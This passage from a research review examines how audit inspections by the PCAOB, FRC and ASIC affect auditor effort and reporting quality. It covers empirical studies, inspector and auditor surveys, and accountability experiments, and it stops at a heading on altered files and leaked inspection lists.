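Clients and investors may care more about whether a regulator can inspect an auditor than about what the inspection report contains. *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) found that foreign auditors gained 4% to 6% in market share after the PCAOB inspected them. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* (Chen and Conaway, 2022) studied the firms that audit the overseas operations of American multinationals, and found that investors reacted badly to news that a foreign government had denied the PCAOB access to such firms. Both results concern auditors abroad, whose work American investors and many local clients may find hard to judge in other ways.

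### Limits of the measures

None of these researchers could observe whether an auditor missed an error, so they used proxies such as accruals, warnings and share prices. Aobdia tested the common proxies and found them weak, and notes that there is little agreement about which are best.

A poor proxy does not necessarily produce a false effect. If abnormal accruals vary for many reasons unrelated to inspection, those reasons affect both groups in much the same way and mostly cancel out. They still make a real improvement harder to detect, so a study that finds no effect may have used too noisy a measure. A proxy that inspection can change directly is a more serious problem. Frightened auditors issue more warnings, and a new regulator can reassure investors, whether or not audits improve. Abnormal accruals are noisier than these measures but harder for an auditor to change just for show, so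 the accruals results from abroad deserve some weight alongside the larger American result on investors.

Several of the studies also measure the effects of more than file inspection. The PCAOB introduced new standards, inspections and penalties together, and Gipper and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate their effects. Lamoreaux's comparison comes closer to isolating inspection, because auditors in countries that barred inspectors still had to meet the same American requirements. But a government that keeps inspectors out may also keep audit papers from leaving the country, which makes it harder to punish bad work, so his estimate may include some of the effect of enforcement.

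The data are also old. The share-price study stops in mid-2008, and most of the others depend on an auditor's first contact with PCAOB inspectors. They measure what happened when public inspection began, which is a poor guide to whether regulators should now read more files or fewer. Early effects may also overstate later ones, as in Heyes's model, because audit firms have had twenty years since 2004 to learn what inspectors want to see in the files.

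### Britain and the rest of Europe

There is little causal evidence on British inspections, and it is less favourable than the American evidence. Researchers in the UK have one advantage over those in the US, because the FRC publishes a list of the audits it has inspected.

In a working paper, *The Impact of the FRC Audit Inspection Program on Audit Effort*, Ai, Livne and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors worked harder when they expected inspection or after they had been inspected. Auditors of companies in the FRC's priority industries know that their chance of inspection has risen, so if they feared inspection, they should have worked harder than other auditors. The researchers measured effort by audit fees, the number of risks that auditors reported publicly, and materiality (the size of error that auditors treat as important). They found no sign of extra effort in the priority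 industries. On average, auditors also did not increase their effort after the FRC had inspected their work.

Companies' reporting also did not generally improve after an inspection. It improved only among large companies in the priority industries whose auditors did put in more effort. The researchers doubt that the FRC's inspections, as they stood, were effective.

The average may hide a change among the audits that were graded poorly. About four in five inspected audits get one of the FRC's top two grades, and those teams have little reason to change. If the remaining fifth increased their effort by 10%, the average would rise by only 2%, which would be hard to detect in audit fees. Fees are also an imperfect measure of work, since the firm and the client negotiate them, often in advance. A study that compares inspected audits with other audits by the same firms, or compares one industry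 with another, cannot detect an improvement the FRC has brought about everywhere.

*FRC Quality Inspections and Materiality Judgment* used data on listed British companies from 2017 to 2022 and found that auditors lowered materiality after an inspection. For example, the auditor of a company with a £40 million profit might have treated errors above £2 million as material before the inspection and errors above £1.6 million after it. In principle, the lower threshold requires the team to test more. The same offices also lowered materiality in audits that had not been inspected, but audit quality did not improve. The researchers described this as symbolic compliance.

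Their reading is plausible, because writing down a lower materiality figure takes little work and the figure appears in the auditor's public report. But an insensitive measure of quality could have given the same result. The two British studies also disagree to some extent, since Ai and colleagues used materiality as one of their measures and found no general increase in effort. Different samples or periods may explain the disagreement.

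Cross-country evidence is more favourable but not very firm. *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2026) compared countries that set up public oversight bodies at different times. It found some evidence that audits improved as a result, but the result depended on the measure of audit quality and the research design. The data run from 2000 to 2019, according to an interview Carson and colleagues gave to their university, so they include many years after the first inspections.

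Countries with strong institutions, civil law systems and a lot of press coverage of audit quality adopted oversight sooner, so the timing was not random. Audits in some of these countries might have improved anyway, and press attention could have pushed auditors to do better before inspections began.

The study also found suggestive but mixed links between audit quality and the design of the oversight body, including the strength of its enforcement powers and whether it discloses inspection findings. According to Amsterdam Business School's *How jurisdictions oversee auditors* (2026), the European Commission opened a consultation on reforming audit supervision in September 2025, and one of the researchers contributed to it.

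### What inspectors see auditors change

In *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, Hanlon and Shroff (2022) asked inspectors what auditors do differently after an inspection, which statistical studies of accounts cannot show. They surveyed 170 inspectors, or 27% of the inspection staff, in 20 countries including the US and the UK. Of these inspectors, 78% said that auditors frequently or very frequently changed their procedures because of inspections. The table gives the share who said the same about more specific changes.

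| Response to inspectors' feedback | Inspectors who see it frequently or very frequently |
|---|---|
| More documentation | 86% |
| Training across the firm | 83% |
| More testing | 64% |
| Closer scrutiny of managers' estimates | 64% |
| Changes to the firm's own reviews of its audits | 62% |
| Taking weaker partners off the audits of public companies | 39% |
| Changes to controls over auditors' independence | 38% |
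| Changes to how the firm pays partners | 30% |

More inspectors see extra documentation than see extra testing, which is what we would expect if firms were polishing their files for inspectors. But a team that does more testing will also write more down. Firms also seem unlikely to take a partner off an audit just for appearances, since that is much more expensive than adding a memo.

Inspectors have an obvious reason to believe that their work matters, so Hanlon and Shroff checked their answers against an independent measure, abnormal accruals in each country. After inspections began, accruals improved more in countries where inspectors reported more testing, closer scrutiny of estimates, the removal of weaker partners or more documentation. The documentation result suggests that at least some of the extra paperwork was useful. With only 20 countries, however, this check cannot show which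 changes were responsible for the improvement, since firms may well make several of them together.

When asked why auditors respond, 80% of the inspectors agreed that auditors want to keep criticism out of the inspection report, and 74% agreed that they want to avoid enforcement and fines. In most countries the law prevents the regulator from publishing its findings on individual firms, so many regulators cannot make full use of the first motive. Lennox and Pittman found that clients paid little attention to the reports, so audit firms may overestimate how much clients care, or they may dislike public criticism for other reasons, such as its effect on partners' careers or on how the regulator treats them next time.

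Inspectors also described why feedback sometimes fails. More than half agreed that auditors ignore it when they believe the fault was a one-off. Many thought that some auditors care more about keeping fees low than about doing better audits. Clients may prefer this, since they see the fee but not the quality of the work.

The inspectors' working conditions also made a difference. Most had weak financial or career incentives to find faults, and said they had taken the job for its hours and because auditing interested them. After inspections began, accruals were more likely to improve where the regulator had a formal programme for evaluating its inspections. Inspection had less effect on accruals in countries where inspectors thought audit firms obtained confidential information about which audits would be inspected.

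## How audit effort moved after inspections

The PCAOB's confidential records are more direct evidence of what auditors did than accruals or share prices. The records identify the audits that inspectors reviewed and, for the largest firms, record how many hours each team worked.

*The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (Aobdia, 2018) used these records to follow audits in the years after an inspection. Aobdia, then a research fellow at the PCAOB, had inspection data for 2003 to 2013 and audit hours by seniority for 2008 to 2013 at the eight largest firms. According to Kellogg Insight, the PCAOB checked that he disclosed nothing confidential but could not block his results.

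| | Inspectors found a Part I deficiency | Inspectors found none |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the client's audit | Rose 9% the next year, and partners' hours rose 20% | Fell two years later |
| Quality of the client's accounts | Fewer restatements two years later | Fell the next year |
| Chance that the client changed auditors | Rose | Fell |

### After a finding

Aobdia rejects some audit firms' argument that inspectors' findings were differences of judgement or minor paperwork faults, because partners would hardly work so many more hours over missing documents. But partners also review paperwork, so the later fall in restatements is better evidence than the extra hours that the audits improved. Audits improved most when the PCAOB had also criticised the firm's quality controls. More hours on one client may not help much if the fault lies in the firm's training or methods.

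Findings also led auditors to work more hours on audits that the inspectors had not inspected, if the same office or partner had received a finding on another audit. Enforcement seems to have a similar effect. Liu and Matsuno cite a 2022 study by Lamoreaux and colleagues, which found that offices of large audit firms improved after the PCAOB took action against other offices of the same firm.

These spillovers could easily outweigh the direct effect. At each of the largest firms, inspectors reviewed about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year and faulted 28% of those 50, or about 14. If all audits were the same size, a 1% rise in hours on ten other audits for each faulted one would add more work than the 9% rise on the faulted audit itself.

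Some clients also left their auditor after an inspection finding, at least at the larger firms. Lennox and Pittman had found that clients took little notice of the PCAOB's public reports, but those reports don't name the companies. A company usually learns of a finding on its own audit, often because its contract requires the auditor to disclose it, so the fear of losing the client is part of the deterrent. Large firms also became more likely to drop a difficult client after a finding, so some of the departures were the auditor's choice. Aobdia did not see this pattern at smaller firms, and he speculates that some of their clients prefer an auditor who asks fewer questions.

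### After a clean inspection

Auditors who passed an inspection may have become complacent. "They might tend to relax a little," Aobdia told Kellogg Insight. They also had a practical reason to do less work, because inspectors are less likely to review the same audit the year after it passes.

A kinder explanation is that the team had been doing more than the standard requires, learned this from the inspection and cut the surplus. Audits can contain needless work. In *Does the Organization and Culture of the Largest Audit Firms* (2016), a set of slides with early results, Aobdia compared the eight largest firms' hours with the PCAOB's criticisms of their quality controls. Teams worked longer hours at firms the PCAOB had criticised for their leadership's attitude to quality or for their audit methods. A firm that had fixed all its quality control problems used about 7% fewer hours per audit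 than one that had fixed none, although its reviewing partners, who check an audit before the firm signs it, worked more. Its clients also had fewer restatements. These estimates are less certain than the large number of audits suggests, because they cover only eight firms and five years of hours.

Clients' accounts got worse after their audit teams had a clean inspection, which should not have happened if the teams had cut only needless work. The decline began a year before the hours fell, so the cut in hours cannot explain how it started. The teams may have become less careful before they cut their hours. Chance may also have played a part, since some audits pass in an unusually good year and would have looked worse the next year anyway, just as some faulted audits would have improved.

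Firms that specialised in the client's industry did not reduce their hours or audit quality after a pass. Specialists should be at least as good as others at recognising needless work, so if a pass mainly showed firms which work was needless, specialists should have cut it too. Aobdia attributes this to their clients, who hire them for better audits and expect more than the minimum. He concludes that firms in several situations move towards doing just enough work to avoid a finding. This explanation seems more likely than complacency, and it means a yes-or-no finding gives firms little reason to exceed the standard.

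Aobdia considers the overall effect of inspection positive. Whether total hours rose on the inspected audits depends on how far they fell after a pass. Passes were so much more common than findings that, if the audits were of similar size, a fall of more than 3.5% after passes would outweigh the 9% rise after findings. The overall effect would then be positive only if extra work on other audits made up for the lost hours.

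Hours are also an imperfect measure of effort, as Liu and Matsuno point out, because the same number may be ample for a simple client and too few for a complex one. They propose to sort audit firms into high and low effort by their hours, and then correct for mistakes in the sorting:

*true share* = (*observed share* − (1 − *ρ*)) / (2*ρ* − 1)

where *ρ* is the chance that hours put a firm in the right group. Suppose *ρ* is 80%, and hours suggest high effort at 60% of firms with a recent finding and 50% of the others. The true shares would be 67% and 50%, so random mistakes would have hidden part of the difference. But the mistakes may not be random, since extra hours of paperwork after a finding would look like extra effort.

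### Inspections that partners can see coming

Large audit firms also inspect their own audits, and partners can often tell which ones their colleagues will review. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort and Financial Reporting Quality*, Aobdia and Petacchi (2023) found that teams concentrated their effort on the audits that the firm later chose to inspect, which made a good rating more likely. After a good rating, teams returned to their earlier level of effort. After a bad one, they worked harder on that client's later audits.

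For instance, a partner with four clients might know that her firm reviews one of her audits every three years and usually picks the biggest. When her turn comes, she can assign an extra manager to that audit and read more of the file herself. The firm then rates her best-staffed audit and learns little about the other three.

Versions of the study differ on whether the extra effort improved the accounts. In a working paper, *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, Aobdia and Petacchi reported better accounts only at firms with effective internal inspections, both for work before an inspection and for work after a bad rating. They thought the extra effort at other firms probably included "excessive documentation".

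In the published version, Aobdia and Petacchi still report that the work after a bad rating improved the accounts if the PCAOB had not found the firm's internal inspections deficient. They no longer apply that condition to the year of the inspection itself, for which they report "some evidence" of better accounts, and they infer that internal inspections deter auditors from shirking. They also now describe the inspections as "often predictable" rather than "highly predictable", as they had in one draft.

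BDO is an example of weak internal inspection. In 2012, PCAOB inspectors reviewed three BDO audits that the firm's own inspectors had already read, and found six serious deficiencies. BDO's inspectors had missed all six, even though they had reviewed the relevant areas and rated two of the audits unsatisfactory. Aobdia quotes the case from the PCAOB's report in his 2016 slides.

These results complicate regulators' plans to rely more on firms' own quality controls. If the FRC's corroboratory inspections cover only files that the firm has reviewed, inspectors may agree with every rating and still learn little about audits that nobody prepared for review. To learn about those, they would also need to read files that the firm's reviewers skipped. According to the Center for Audit Quality, the PCAOB already considers firms' internal findings when it chooses which audits to inspect, so a partner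 who prepares well for an internal review may also make a PCAOB inspection less likely.

### Work on the accounts that inspectors criticised

PCAOB inspectors have focused on different parts of the audit over time. After 2009, for example, the PCAOB told them to concentrate on audits of internal controls, partly because auditors were issuing fewer adverse opinions. DeFond and Lennox, who recount this change, found that adverse opinions rose after inspectors criticized these audits. Other researchers have looked for similar changes in particular accounts.

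Stuber and Hogan (2021), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?*, studied banks' allowances for loans they expect to go bad. When inspectors found more faults in audits of these allowances, the allowances became more cautious and less accurate. They found no such response in audits of private companies, which the PCAOB does not inspect. If auditors had learned a better way to test allowances, they would probably have used it for private clients too. Stuber and Hogan suspect that audit firms were protecting themselves from inspectors, possibly at the expense of audit quality.

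In a made-up example, a bank will eventually lose $20 million on its loans. It first plans an allowance of $21 million, then raises the allowance to $26 million after its auditor objects. The higher figure is less accurate but safer for the auditor, because an inspector is more likely to question an allowance that looks too low. It also lets the bank report higher profits later, when it releases the $6 million it did not need.

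Deloitte's clients also became more cautious in their tax accounts, though possibly for a better reason. In its 2007 inspection, the PCAOB criticised Deloitte's quality controls, including those over tax audits. It published the criticism in October 2011 because the firm had not improved enough (Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011)). *Do Income Tax-Related Deficiencies in Publicly Disclosed PCAOB Part II Reports* (Drake, Goldman and Lusch, 2016) found that Deloitte's clients wrote down more of the future tax savings they had recorded as assets, and set aside more for tax claims that the authorities might reject.

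Later, these figures no longer differed significantly from those at clients of the other annually inspected firms. This suggests that Deloitte had been too lenient and then caught up with its rivals, whereas the banks' auditors seem to have gone too far. But matching its rivals does not prove the new figures were accurate.

Inspectors' criticism may work better where auditors can check a figure against outside evidence. Dee, Gunny and Strawser, in *Do Investors Perceive Improvements in Fair Value Accounting for Investment Assets After PCAOB Inspections?*, studied investments that companies carry at estimated market value. After more criticism from inspectors, investors seemed to place more trust in "level 2" values, which companies base on observable market data such as the prices of similar assets. Their trust in "level 3" values, which depend on the company's own assumptions, did not improve.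 An auditor can document more work on those assumptions without making them more reliable.

This evidence does not show whether auditors neglected the accounts that inspectors cared less about. The studies of loan losses, taxes and market values focused on areas that inspectors had criticised, and Aobdia measured hours for the whole audit rather than for each account. In the experiment with 182 auditors mentioned earlier, participants planned to take hours away from riskier accounts that inspectors were less likely to read, but the client was imaginary.

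The closest evidence from real audits is a comparison between clients. Christensen, Newton and Wilkins (2024), in *Costs and Benefits of a Risk-Based PCAOB Inspection Regime*, found that auditors respond to the risk that inspectors will choose a client, in addition to the risk that its accounts are wrong. The drawback is that when staff are stretched, auditors seem to pay less attention to clients that inspectors are unlikely to choose. The University of Kansas' *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model* describes the benefits as outweighing the costs, while the paper's own summary more cautiously calls both "potential".

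### How well auditors can guess

The PCAOB does not tell a firm which audits, or which parts of them, it will review until shortly before the inspection (Center for Audit Quality). By then it is too late to do missing work, so a team that wants to prepare has to guess beforehand what will be reviewed.

Public information helps researchers study PCAOB inspections despite the secrecy around them. For *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, Aobdia, Li and colleagues used the SEC's website logs from 2007 to 2016 to see which companies' filings the PCAOB's computers had opened. Searches for the clients of smaller audit firms rose by 61% to 132% in the years when the PCAOB inspected those firms, according to George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025). The researchers also had the names of 40 KPMG clients from a criminal trial over leaked inspection plans.

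The PCAOB paid more attention to large companies and to those that had changed auditors, restated their accounts or lost their chief financial officer. Min Shen, one of the researchers, says the PCAOB inspects the audits of companies such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase almost every year. Much of this information about companies is public before the auditor signs the audit report, so an audit team can often tell that the PCAOB is likely to inspect its work.

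In the paper's internet appendix, Aobdia, Li and colleagues report that their model, given one inspected KPMG audit and one other, would rank the inspected one as more likely to be inspected about 96% of the time. A partner guessing next year's list would probably do worse, because the researchers tested the model on the same audits they fitted it to. *The PCAOB Inspection Process* (2022), an earlier study of one large firm by Christensen, Newton and Wilkins, reached 78%.

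Both levels of accuracy would change a partner's incentives. The table assumes that inspectors choose 50 of a firm's 1,000 audits and that the scores in each group follow a bell curve.

| How often the guess ranks the inspected audit higher | Inspections among the 100 likeliest audits | Chance of inspection for each of those | Chance for each of the other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 5 | 5% | 5% |
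| 78% | 20 | 20% | 3% |
| 96% | 41 | 41% | 1% |

In the spare-parts example, the firm does the stock test only if the chance of inspection is above 8%. If it has no good guess about which audits will be inspected, it polishes all 1,000 files instead. With either of the better guesses, it does the test on the 100 audits most likely to be inspected and skips it on the other 900.

This would matter less if the PCAOB chose the audits that most needed checking. Aobdia, Li and colleagues argue that it relies too much on conspicuous events that already suggest a poor audit. The inspections they inferred from their model had no link with later restatements. A simple model based on past public data also predicted misstatements slightly better than the PCAOB's searches. It ranked a company with a misstatement above one without 61% of the time, compared with 59% for the searches. If the PCAOB adopted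 such a model, audit firms could copy it to predict which audits would be inspected.

Random selection is harder to anticipate, and Aobdia recommends it to stop effort from falling after a clean inspection. The PCAOB has selected more audits this way, and its *Staff Preview 2022 Inspection Observations* mentions "an element of selection unpredictability". But inspectors chose only 12 of EY's audits at random in 2025. If they chose 12 at random from a firm with 1,000 audits, each audit would have a 1.2% chance of being picked, which is too low to make the firm in the example do the stock test.

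About 33 random picks would be enough if the firm could not fake its files. If the PCAOB replaced 21 of the 48 audits it chose for risk with random ones, it would find roughly three fewer deficient audits a year at that firm, going by the rates at EY and Deloitte. The riskiest audits would still face a high chance of inspection. But if the firm could polish its files as easily as in the example, the PCAOB would need about 80 random picks, more than it now inspects at any one firm.

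## What auditors say and how they behave in experiments

Records of hours do not show how auditors split their time between testing and paperwork, so researchers have asked auditors what inspection changed. Many say that it improved audits and also led firms to produce a lot of paperwork for the inspectors.

### Surveys and interviews

Some partners prepare for inspection by guessing which of their audits inspectors will pick. Houston and Stefaniak surveyed 107 partners for *Audit Partner Perceptions of Post-Audit Review Mechanisms* (2013), which compares PCAOB inspections with firms' internal reviews. In a 2009 paper, they reported that 62% of partners said they could anticipate the PCAOB's choices or tried to, and 63% said the same of internal reviews. The study by Aobdia and Petacchi suggests that partners' guesses about internal reviews are often right.

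Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter (2019), in *PCAOB Inspections*, collected 55 surveys and held 20 interviews with US auditors of different ranks and firms between 2012 and 2017. The auditors thought inspection had improved audit quality. But they described the inspectors as prosecutor, judge and jury, and said firms cared so much about passing that they documented too much and ticked boxes when they should have been thinking.

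Some auditors felt that becoming a good auditor had meant becoming a weaker accountant. Someone who knows every required step for testing a lease, but is unsure how the lease should appear in the accounts, could complete all the steps and miss the error. Some also thought that the stress of inspection would make it harder to attract and keep talented people, though the researchers did not count how many people left.

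Johnson, Keune and Winchel (2019) interviewed 20 experienced auditors for *U.S. Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process*. The auditors said that wanting a clean inspection report had substantially changed their firms' procedures and quality control. They did not trust the PCAOB much, and the researchers concluded that the auditors complied because they feared enforcement, without agreeing with the PCAOB about what makes a good audit. Some said they weighed the costs of compliance against the benefits, much like the auditor in the deterrence model.

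If auditors comply mainly out of fear, they should comply less when the regulator weakens. These interviews took place well before the recent changes at the PCAOB, and advice such as King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* may mean that firms now fear it less.

Australian partners made similar complaints. Dowling, Knechel and Moroney (2018), in *Public Oversight of Audit Firms*, interviewed regulators and partners, who thought the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) had moved from collaboration to coercion. Firms responded by making more checklists compulsory to show inspectors that they had complied. Some partners worried that these changes reduced the risk of a bad inspection without necessarily improving the audit. The study covered only 11 partners and four regulators, interviewed in 2012 and 2013, according to Monash Business School's *Regulator’s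 tough love is a slippery slope*.

The partners particularly disliked ASIC's assumption that undocumented work had not been done. When auditors told inspectors that they had questioned the managers, the inspectors asked how an inspector could know that. The question was reasonable because the printing firm's auditor, who did no work, could have said the same thing.

Australian testimony from 2012 may be weak evidence about Australia today. ASIC has not published audit firms' results since June 2022, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Update on the regulation of auditing in Australia inquiry*. The Australian Treasury concluded after a 2024 consultation that people did not see ASIC's surveillance and enforcement as a strong deterrent, according to Accounting Times' *Treasury documents reveal mixed views on audit regulation in PwC aftermath* (2026).

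The largest of these interview projects is a British one, done for the FRC's *Audit Firm Culture Report*. At seven large firms, the research agency BritainThinks held 21 focus groups in 2022 with 120 auditors below partner level, and interviewed 21 partners. The agency picked the 120 at random from staff lists, but the partners took part because they were considered examples of good auditing, so they may have spoken more favourably about inspection than other partners would have.

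Many of these auditors said that the FRC's criticism had led firms to build scepticism into their training and paperwork. One junior auditor praised a "scepticism template" that made the team justify each estimate. But many senior auditors and partners thought the FRC's documentation demands had grown and were unclear. Both views could be right, because a template that teaches beginners which questions to ask may only slow down partners who already ask them.

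### Interested witnesses

Auditors whose pay or careers depend on inspections are not neutral judges of them. Partners told BritainThinks that a poor grade could damage their reputation, salary, bonus and chances of winning new clients. Small firms can lose even more. In *PCAOB Inspections of Smaller CPA Firms*, Daugherty and Tervo (2010) asked the leaders of smaller firms about their first inspection. Daugherty later told Compliance Week that firms with a single listed client suffer most from a bad report and typically lose that client to another small firm.

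Auditors can also have reasons to praise inspection. In 2013, the PCAOB's chair, James Doty, told a conference that audit firms said they believed inspection had improved audits (Gonzalez 2013, *Per Jim Doty, The Firms Think PCAOB Inspections Improve Audit Quality*). Firms have an obvious motive for telling their regulator this. The auditors who said the same to Westermann and colleagues were talking to academics and also had many complaints about inspectors, so their praise is more convincing.

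Christensen and colleagues (2016) surveyed auditors and investors and found that auditors define audit quality as compliance with auditing standards, while investors think of the individual auditor's competence. An auditor who says that inspection improved quality may therefore mean mainly that files now meet the standards.

Their complaints also need some discounting, because at least some of the strongest seem to have come from firms with real problems. *A Multi-Method Analysis of the PCAOB’s Relationship With the Audit Profession* examined large firms' public responses to their early inspection reports, and included interviews with eight inspectors and six partners. Firms that wrote more hostile letters were more likely to have later inspection findings that led a client to restate its accounts, and to have the PCAOB publish criticisms of their quality controls because they had failed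 to fix the problems. Inspectors could not have caused the errors in the clients' accounts, even if they looked harder at firms that had written hostile letters.

Most of the inspectors in Hanlon and Shroff's survey also saw more documentation. Their agreement with auditors means more because the two groups have different interests. Hardly anyone disputes the increase, although auditors complain about it and inspectors count it as progress.

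### Why inspectors may keep finding faults

Some Australian partners accused ASIC of needing to find something wrong every year, which ASIC denied. In *The effects of prevalence induced concept change on audit scepticism judgements*, Richins, Trotman and Yang (2024) tested a more charitable explanation, that people's idea of a bad audit expands as bad audits become rarer.

Richins and colleagues based their experiment on a 2018 psychology study in which people sorted dots into blue and purple. When the researchers showed fewer blue dots, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. Richins and colleagues replaced the dots with more than 100 short descriptions of auditors who showed high, medium or low scepticism in dealing with a problem. One group of participants saw fewer and fewer low-scepticism cases and more high-scepticism ones, while the mix stayed the same for a second group.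 The first group's idea of what counted as sceptical shifted, as people's idea of blue had in the dot study, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Regulatory standards vs audit quality*.

If inspectors behave like this, deficiency rates could stay flat while audits improve. An inspector who always faulted the worst fifth of the files would report a 20% deficiency rate no matter how good the audits became. The fall in US rates in 2025 would then understate the improvement, unless inspectors became more lenient for other reasons.

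But real inspectors have written standards, colleagues who review their findings and firms that dispute them, which should slow any drift. They also read far fewer cases than the participants did, over a much longer time. Richins, who once worked at the PCAOB, suggests regularly showing inspectors examples of very good and very bad audits so that they remember the extremes.

### Judging the reasoning or the answer

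Auditing standards require professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. Experiments can test whether auditors become more sceptical when they expect someone to examine their reasoning, as an inspector would.

In Kim and Trotman's *The comparative effect of process and outcome accountability in enhancing professional scepticism* (2015), some participants expected to justify how they had reached their judgement, and others expected to justify the judgement itself. Each group included novice auditors and audit seniors, who supervise the junior staff on an audit. The researchers measured scepticism in four ways and found more of it among those who expected to justify their reasoning. The difference was larger for novices than for seniors.

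Suppose a client says that its profit margin rose because raw materials became cheaper. An auditor who must explain why she believed this has more reason to look up the suppliers' prices than one who will be judged only on whether the margin was right. A beginner might not think to check the prices unless asked for reasons, while a senior might do it anyway. *Influence of experience and accountability on information use and judgments of accountants* describes another experiment in which accountability mainly affected less experienced accountants.

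In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the psychological research and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People think hardest and most self-critically when they know, before making up their minds, that they will have to answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached their view. They must also not know what the audience thinks. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves tend to defend what they have already decided.

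Public inspection met most of these conditions when it was new. Auditors knew it was coming, and the inspectors were experts who cared about process, but auditors could not yet know exactly what would satisfy the inspectors. Auditors have since had twenty years to learn, so experiments like Kim and Trotman's may apply more to the first years of inspection than to inspection now.

Judging the process is not always better than judging the outcome. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters judged on their accuracy did better than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, those judged on their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge.

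However, the forecasters soon found out whether they had been right, which auditors rarely do, so judging auditors by outcomes would give them far less to learn from.

### Punishing an auditor who finds nothing

Inspectors grade an audit on its process, but junior staff answer first to their own supervisors, who may care more about results. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested this with 96 audit seniors from one firm. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with most of the same materials and 89 more experienced seniors, drawn from two other samples at large international firms.

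In the 2019 version, each senior evaluated Sam, an imaginary junior on the audit of a manufacturer called Madison. Sam noticed that revenue in Madison's sporting goods division had risen by 7%, from $127 million to $136 million, although the division had cut its workforce from 474 people to 381 and its production space by a fifth. Sam investigated, did extra testing and went well over budget.

All the seniors read that the division had moved some work overseas. About half read that this fully explained the odd figures and that the accounts were right. The others read that the overseas operation had been recording revenue too early, so Sam had found a significant misstatement. Sam's reasons for investigating and the work Sam did were the same in both versions.

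The researchers also tried a remedy by showing about half the seniors in each group a note in the budget file explaining why Sam had needed the extra hours. Everyone then rated Sam's overall performance from −5 (below expectations) to +5 (above expectations), where zero meant Sam had met expectations.

| Average rating of Sam | No explanation in the budget | Explanation in the budget | All seniors |
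|---|---|---|---|
| Sam found no misstatement | 1.63 | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| Sam found a misstatement | 3.17 | 3.35 | 3.26 |

Sam's average score was 1.6 points lower when Sam found nothing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.3 points. The closest comparison in the 2016 experiment produced almost the same averages, 1.69 and 3.18. Seniors who read that Sam had found nothing saw less benefit in the investigation and were more inclined to call it "lost time".

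The explanation in the budget made no significant difference to the ratings. But each cell of the table had only about 20 seniors, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. By a standard calculation, the explanation could have narrowed the gap by as much as 1.3 points or widened it by as much as 1.6. The 2016 researchers had no more success with other remedies, such as having Sam consult the supervisor or giving the team more support from the client's audit committee. Even supervisors who had approved the extra work marked the junior down, according to IFAC, the international federation of accountancy bodies.

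Sam still scored above expectations after finding nothing, so the "penalty" was only a smaller reward. Because the experiment had no version in which Sam noticed the odd figures and ignored them, we can't tell whether a junior auditor would do better by keeping quiet.

To see how that could happen, suppose a junior who ignored such a warning sign and finished on budget would get a 2. Investigating would then earn a better rating on average only if it uncovered a misstatement more than about 22% of the time. If most warning signs have innocent explanations, an ambitious junior would learn to leave them alone. (The rating of 2 is invented, and the calculation ignores both conscience and the risk that someone finds the error later.)

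Rewarding auditors for sceptical work that finds nothing can backfire. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found in three experiments that such a reward could make auditors less sceptical on later tasks. Auditors saw the reward as an unexpected gain and then avoided risks that might spoil it, according to North Carolina State University (2021). They became less sensitive to warning signs and less willing to tell their managers about serious ones. Auditors became more sceptical when the supervisor consistently rewarded sceptical work that found nothing.

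This problem could weaken the effect of inspection on junior staff. Even if a partner fears the inspector, the junior who first sees unusual figures may be thinking about the budget. This is consistent with the British focus groups, in which junior auditors and managers said they were unsure how good work at their level led to rewards, and auditors at several levels said tight deadlines left little time for scepticism.

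### Comparing the experiments with real hours

Auditors work harder when they expect someone to check, according to both the experiments and the PCAOB's records. *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections* describes an experiment in which experienced auditors planned their time on a client. US rules require the lead partner to hand over a listed client after five years. Participants who expected a handover planned less effort, but the net change was close to zero when they also faced a high risk of inspection. This effect of inspection risk is similar to the extra effort that Aobdia and Petacchi measured before internal reviews.

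The risk of inspection did not noticeably change the size of the corrections participants would have asked the client to make. More planned hours do not help investors much if the accounts stay the same. The expected handover also led partners to spend less time on work likely to improve the audit and more on documentation.

Auditors describe constant pressure to satisfy inspectors, which is harder to reconcile with Aobdia's data, where teams cut their hours after a clean inspection. Auditors may feel pressure across the firm and still do less work for a client whose audit has just passed inspection. Some may also exaggerate the pressure.

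Auditors' complaints about paperwork also cannot explain why restatements fell after a finding. Inspection can lead to both useless documents and better auditing on the same engagement. The interviews are better at revealing the useless documents than at measuring the improvement in auditing.

Kim and Trotman measured scepticism, which is harder to compare with Aobdia's audit hours because an auditor can spend many hours on an audit without doubting anything. More scepticism is also not always better. An auditor who questions everything will catch more errors but will also waste time on correct figures, and the banks' excessive loan allowances suggest that inspection can lead to too much caution.

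Short experiments also leave out much of what makes real audits difficult. In the focus groups, auditors described clients who sent documents late and still expected the audit to finish on time. Some junior staff and managers said that directors and partners had dismissed problems without explanation, or that documentation had changed to keep the client happy. Sam's supervisor faced none of this, with no risk of losing Madison as a client and no finance director waiting for the auditors to finish.

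Experiments also differ from real inspections in timing. Participants usually know they will be asked to explain their judgement, and they do so within the hour. Real auditors don't know whether their work will be inspected, and any inspection comes months later. They keep the file until then, and some have falsified it in that time.

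## Cases of altered files and leaked inspection lists

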